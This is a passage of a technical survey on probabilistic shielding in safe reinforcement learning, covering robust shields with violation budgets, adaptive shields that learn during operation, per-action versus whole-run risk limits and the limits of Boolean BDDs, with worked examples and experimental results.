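Often nobody knows exactly what the environment can do, and the engineer has only recordings or a simulator. Such data cannot prove that an event is impossible. Suppose 10,000 trials of an action never led to a crash. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash probability then runs from 0 to about 0.037 per cent. If the true probability were at the upper end, another 10,000 trials would have a 97.5 per cent chance of including at least one crash.

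*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a common workaround, which is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If this minimum is 1 per cent and every trial ends in the same state, 368 trials are enough to rule out any other outcome at the same confidence level. The minimum has to come from knowledge of the system, because the samples cannot confirm it.

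The paper's shield works with a set of possible probabilities for each state and action, usually given as intervals. An imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities from these sets. The lowest risk β(s) that the agent can guarantee from state s is 1 if a violation has already occurred, and otherwise satisfies

β(s) = minₐ max_μ E_μ[β(s′)],

where a is the agent's action, μ is a probability distribution that the adversary may choose, and E_μ is the expected value under it.

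The shield starts with a violation budget p, the highest acceptable probability of violating the safety property over the whole run. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least β for that state, and the worst-case expected budget must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the current budget is 0.10, and an action leads to state A with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise to state B. Budgets of 0.15 for A and 0.025 for B are acceptable because the worst case is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.10.

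The paper proves that every policy that respects these budgets violates the property with probability at most p, whatever the adversary does, and that such a policy can always continue. If the true probabilities lie in the learned sets, the same limit holds in the real environment. The intervals are wide because they must all be correct at once. With 32 states and two actions there are up to 2,048 transitions, so an overall error probability of 5 per cent allows about 0.0024 per cent for each interval.

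A further theorem shows that the shield loses little reward compared with the best safe policy if the sequence of labels and actions determines the full history. This condition fails if, for instance, the drone's labels omit a randomly drawn delivery address. The safety theorem doesn't need this condition, but it assumes the labels are correct.

The experiments compared robust shields with shields that treated observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The frequency-based shields often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level wherever the program could build one. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the probability intervals so wide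 that no robust shield existed.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Fifteen episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 18 per cent, so the theorem is much better evidence than these measurements for the robust shields.

### Shields that learn while they run

A fixed model that allows for every plausible environment can make a shield very cautious. Feng and colleagues instead let the shield narrow its assumptions during operation. In one example, a train runs on track of unknown slope. At first, the shield assumes the steepest downhill slope that the engineer considers possible. As measurements arrive, it computes tighter bounds on the slope and permits acceleration closer to the stopping point. The engineer proves in advance that the shield is safe whenever the bounds are correct, using a logic for systems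 that combine programs with differential equations.

The measurements are noisy, so each bound includes a margin. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the margin for an average of n measurements at the same place is

σ · z / √n,

where z depends on the accepted probability of error. For one in a million, z is about 4.75. With σ = 0.1 metres per second squared, one measurement needs a margin of 0.48 and the average of 25 measurements needs 0.095. Measurements from elsewhere on the track need an extra margin for how much the slope may have changed.

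A second learned policy chooses which measurements to combine and how much error probability to allocate to each bound. It must choose without access to the measured values, since otherwise it could keep only the favourable ones. It also may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. The total allocated error probability may not exceed a fixed safety budget ε. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its current bounds.

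Feng and colleagues prove that every run is then safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the initial bounds hold and the environment is compatible with the specification. The environment is compatible if the equations of motion allow everything the real system does and the noise follows the stated distribution.

They tested the method in simulation. The "fixed shield" in the table is the same shield without learning.

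| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

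No shielded agent crashed during training or testing. The benefit of learning was clearest for the robot. It does not know where the bridge is, so with the fixed shield it never learned to cross the river. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

The simulations met the compatibility conditions, so they do not test what happens when those conditions fail. A constant sensor error is particularly dangerous because averaging does not remove it. If the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, a bound from a single measurement, with its margin of 0.48, would still nearly always be correct. But a bound from 25 measurements would be wrong about 60 per cent of the time, although its calculated error rate is one in a million.

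### Risk per action and risk per run

The budgets in robust and adaptive shields limit the probability of a violation over a whole run. Many probabilistic shields limit only the risk of each action, and these risks can add up. For example, if the tank's shield permits any action after which the lowest achievable risk of a violation is at most 1/4, it permits "open" in (3, closed, free), which leads to an overflow with probability 1/4. If a policy chooses "open" in this state ten times, the tank overflows at least once with probability 94 per cent.

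Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, set the limit relative to the safest available action. Let val(a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after action a. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield permits a if

δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest value of any action in that state.

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield permits only risk-free actions, for any δ above 0. val(a) measures the risk of an action when the best possible choices follow it, and Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may still cause a violation with high probability.

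Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, using ghost behaviour learned from observation in small mazes. The model checker looked only 10 steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model accumulate over longer periods. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4 to 84 per cent. Pac-Man was caught in the other 16 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the average score improved from −129 to 340, but the agent never won. They explain that a shield looking 10 steps ahead cannot keep several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

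*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses the difference between the two kinds of limit with a three-step example. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The third step always fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit for the whole run is 0.2. Taking one optional risk gives a total failure probability of 0.19, which is within the limit, but taking both gives 0.271. A shield that judges each action by its lowest achievable risk calculates 0.19 both times and permits both. To enforce the limit, it has to track whether the agent has already taken a risk.

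Memory alone does not solve the problem. In another example, the agent enters the left or right room with probability 1/2 each. Each room has a safe action and a bad action that certainly fails, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room is therefore acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. When the agent proposes the bad action in the left room, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that fails only in the left room, but if it permits the bad action in both rooms, it also permits the unacceptable policy.

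Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model for which no shield can make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a limit of 0, a shield can do both, as the tank's shield does. Robust shielding avoids this limitation because its agent must declare its budgets before the random outcome occurs. For example, it could assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. An ordinary trained policy does not supply such budgets, so this shield is harder to add to an existing system.

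Heck and colleagues' own solution builds a shield from recorded decisions. The shield first permits only the safest actions, and the program then adds recorded choices one at a time. Before each addition, the program calculates the risk of the worst policy the new shield would allow and rejects the choice if this risk exceeds the limit. The shield can also grow during operation, but only between episodes, because a shield that changed during a run could permit the bad action in whichever room the agent entered.

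The table compares this method with a shield that permits only the safest actions and with one that limits the risk of each action. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. All three agents were trained for reward without regard to safety.

| Task and limit for the whole run | Safest actions only | Limit per action | Built from recorded decisions |
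|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states, 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, 87,000 states, 20% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

In the first two tasks, the shield with a limit per action blocked nothing and exceeded the limit for the run. In the third, it had a lower risk and blocked fewer choices than the constructed shield, but nothing in its design ensured this. The constructed shields needed tens of thousands of recorded decisions, and their guarantee assumes that the model's probabilities are exact.

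### Why probabilities need more than a Boolean BDD

A BDD can represent the set of states from which the shield can avoid a violation with certainty, but it cannot store how likely a violation is from the other states. In the tank, the lowest achievable risk is 1/2 in (5, open, hold) and 1 in (6, open, hold), but a BDD for the winning region maps both to 0. Multi-terminal BDDs, which probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM use, can store these probabilities because their leaves can hold any number. But merging works only where values are equal, so the diagram can become almost as large as a list of states if nearly every state has its own probability.

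The computation also changes, because probabilities may only approach their final values, whereas sets reach a fixpoint after finitely many rounds. If the policy keeps opening the valve in (3, closed, free), the probability of an overflow after n attempts is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The checker therefore needs sound algorithms like those in Tempest, or an exact method such as solving equations.

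A program can still compute a shield for a large model by splitting the calculation into parts. Jansen and colleagues computed one for the classic Pac-Man maze, whose safety-relevant model had about 10¹² states, through many separate calculations on models of roughly a million states each. This worked because each calculation covered only the next 10 steps and treated the ghosts separately.

A risk limit for the whole run adds a difficulty, because the shield has to keep track of how much risk remains. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this budget can be any real number from 0 to 1, so the shield has infinitely many memory states. Rounding each budget down to one of 100 values would make the memory finite, but could multiply the number of states by 100. The rounding works only if no budget falls below the lowest achievable risk. A CTL check of AG safe would still fail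 for any shield that allows even a small risk.
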